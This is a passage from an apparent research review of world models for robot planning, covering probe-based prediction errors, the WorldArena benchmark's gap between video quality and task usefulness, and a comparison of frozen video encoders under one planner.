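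The severe failure appeared in all three LeWM runs on Cheetah, one of three on Finger and none of the PreJEPA runs, so it is not a general property of world models. In all 11 runs, though, the probe's readings were less accurate for predicted outcomes than for true ones. Some of this gap may arise because the probe was trained only on codes of real frames. The probe also detected only a small part of the true effects on Cheetah, so the very negative scores there are less reliable than the Finger results.

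TD-MPC2 is a planning model that learns partly by predicting rewards. Vakalis compared five released sizes of it on Cheetah, again using probes to measure each one's error in predicting the body's future state. Models with larger state errors earned lower returns, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Engineers usually monitor reward prediction error, but it was small and nearly equal across the five models. The largest model had one of the best reward predictions but the worst state predictions, and its return collapsed. The correlation is only suggestive because it comes from five related models on one task.

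On the same measure of future state, LeWM made less than half the error of TD-MPC2 (0.384 against 0.840), even though the same family of LeWM models predicted the effects of motor pulses very badly. Both results can hold because much of a running body's future state follows from how it is already moving, whichever pulse the motors receive.

A planner would benefit from knowing which predictions to trust. A common method is to train several copies of the dynamics network and treat disagreement between them as a sign of error. With five copies of PreJEPA, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the true error for actions like those of a trained controller, but only 0.03 for random actions. Disagreement therefore fails to identify poor predictions for unfamiliar actions, which a planner's random search is likely to try.

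### Whether good-looking video helps a robot

Models that generate video are much easier to score on appearance than on usefulness, so it matters whether the two go together. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena*, tested 14 models on 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. They scored the videos with 16 measures, covering sharpness, motion, consistency, physics, depth and obedience to instructions, and averaged these into one number, the EWMScore. They also tested each model in three practical roles:

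- **Source of training data.** The model generates videos, a second network infers the robot's actions from the model's internal features, and the researchers measure how much a robot policy improves when it trains on the result.
- **Test environment.** Several policies of different quality act inside the generated world. The score is the correlation between their success rates there and in the real simulator.
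- **Planner.** The model generates a video of the task from the first frame and an instruction, a second network turns it into actions, and the simulator carries them out.

Shang and colleagues report a significant gap between visual quality and performance on the robot tasks, and high visual quality does not necessarily bring strong task performance. The EWMScore agreed well with human ratings, but the raters were also judging videos, so this agreement shows that the score captures what people notice, but not that it measures what a robot needs.

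Some of the gap comes from what the 16 measures reward. One of them, action following, measures how much a model's videos differ when it is given three different instructions for the same first frame. A model that produces three different wrong videos does well on this measure. Two other measures reward strong motion whether or not it is the right motion.

A low score on a practical test doesn't always mean the world model is poor. In the planner and training-data roles, the score also depends on the added network that produces the actions, so a good world model can fail because that network is weak. In the test-environment role, a vision-language model decides whether each generated attempt succeeded, and such judges make frequent mistakes. Practical scores are still closer than visual ones to what an engineer wants to know.

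Few benchmarks make this comparison. According to Shang and colleagues, only three of eight earlier benchmarks test models as planners, one tests them as environments for evaluating policies, and none tests them as sources of training data. World-in-World, one of the three, combines planning tests with scores for visual quality, motion and control.

### Different encoders with the same planner

Comparisons of complete systems change many things at once. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* reports a more controlled experiment that changed only the encoder and kept the planner and the design of the dynamics network the same. The four encoders, all frozen and of similar size, were V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2.1, VideoMAEv2 and VideoPrism.

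In a simulated manipulation task, the planner succeeded almost every time with either V-JEPA encoder and failed in most episodes with the other two. Only the V-JEPA encoders kept a usable success rate on corrupted or partly hidden images. They also kept most of their advantage on a task the dynamics network had not trained on.

V-JEPA had also done better in tests of the encoders alone, but only on some measures. Probes on its features were better at naming actions and at telling real contact from pretended contact. On clips played backwards, probes on V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 were also the most likely to switch to the opposite action, such as from pushing to pulling. VideoMAEv2 scored highest on a standard measure of how far apart the classes lie in feature space, and VideoPrism had the most stable features under corruption, but neither encoder helped the planner much.

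The features that work best for judging videos may not be the best for planning. Ge and colleagues favoured features from VideoMAE-v2 over those used in ordinary FVD because they respond more strongly to unnatural motion, but the planner mostly failed when it used that encoder.

The experiment doesn't establish that V-JEPA's advantage comes from the way it learns, because the four encoders also differ in their training videos and two of them are versions of the same model. The amount of training data is unlikely to explain the advantage on the tests of the encoder alone, since V-JEPA 1 came close to V-JEPA 2 on those tests after training on about a tenth as much video.
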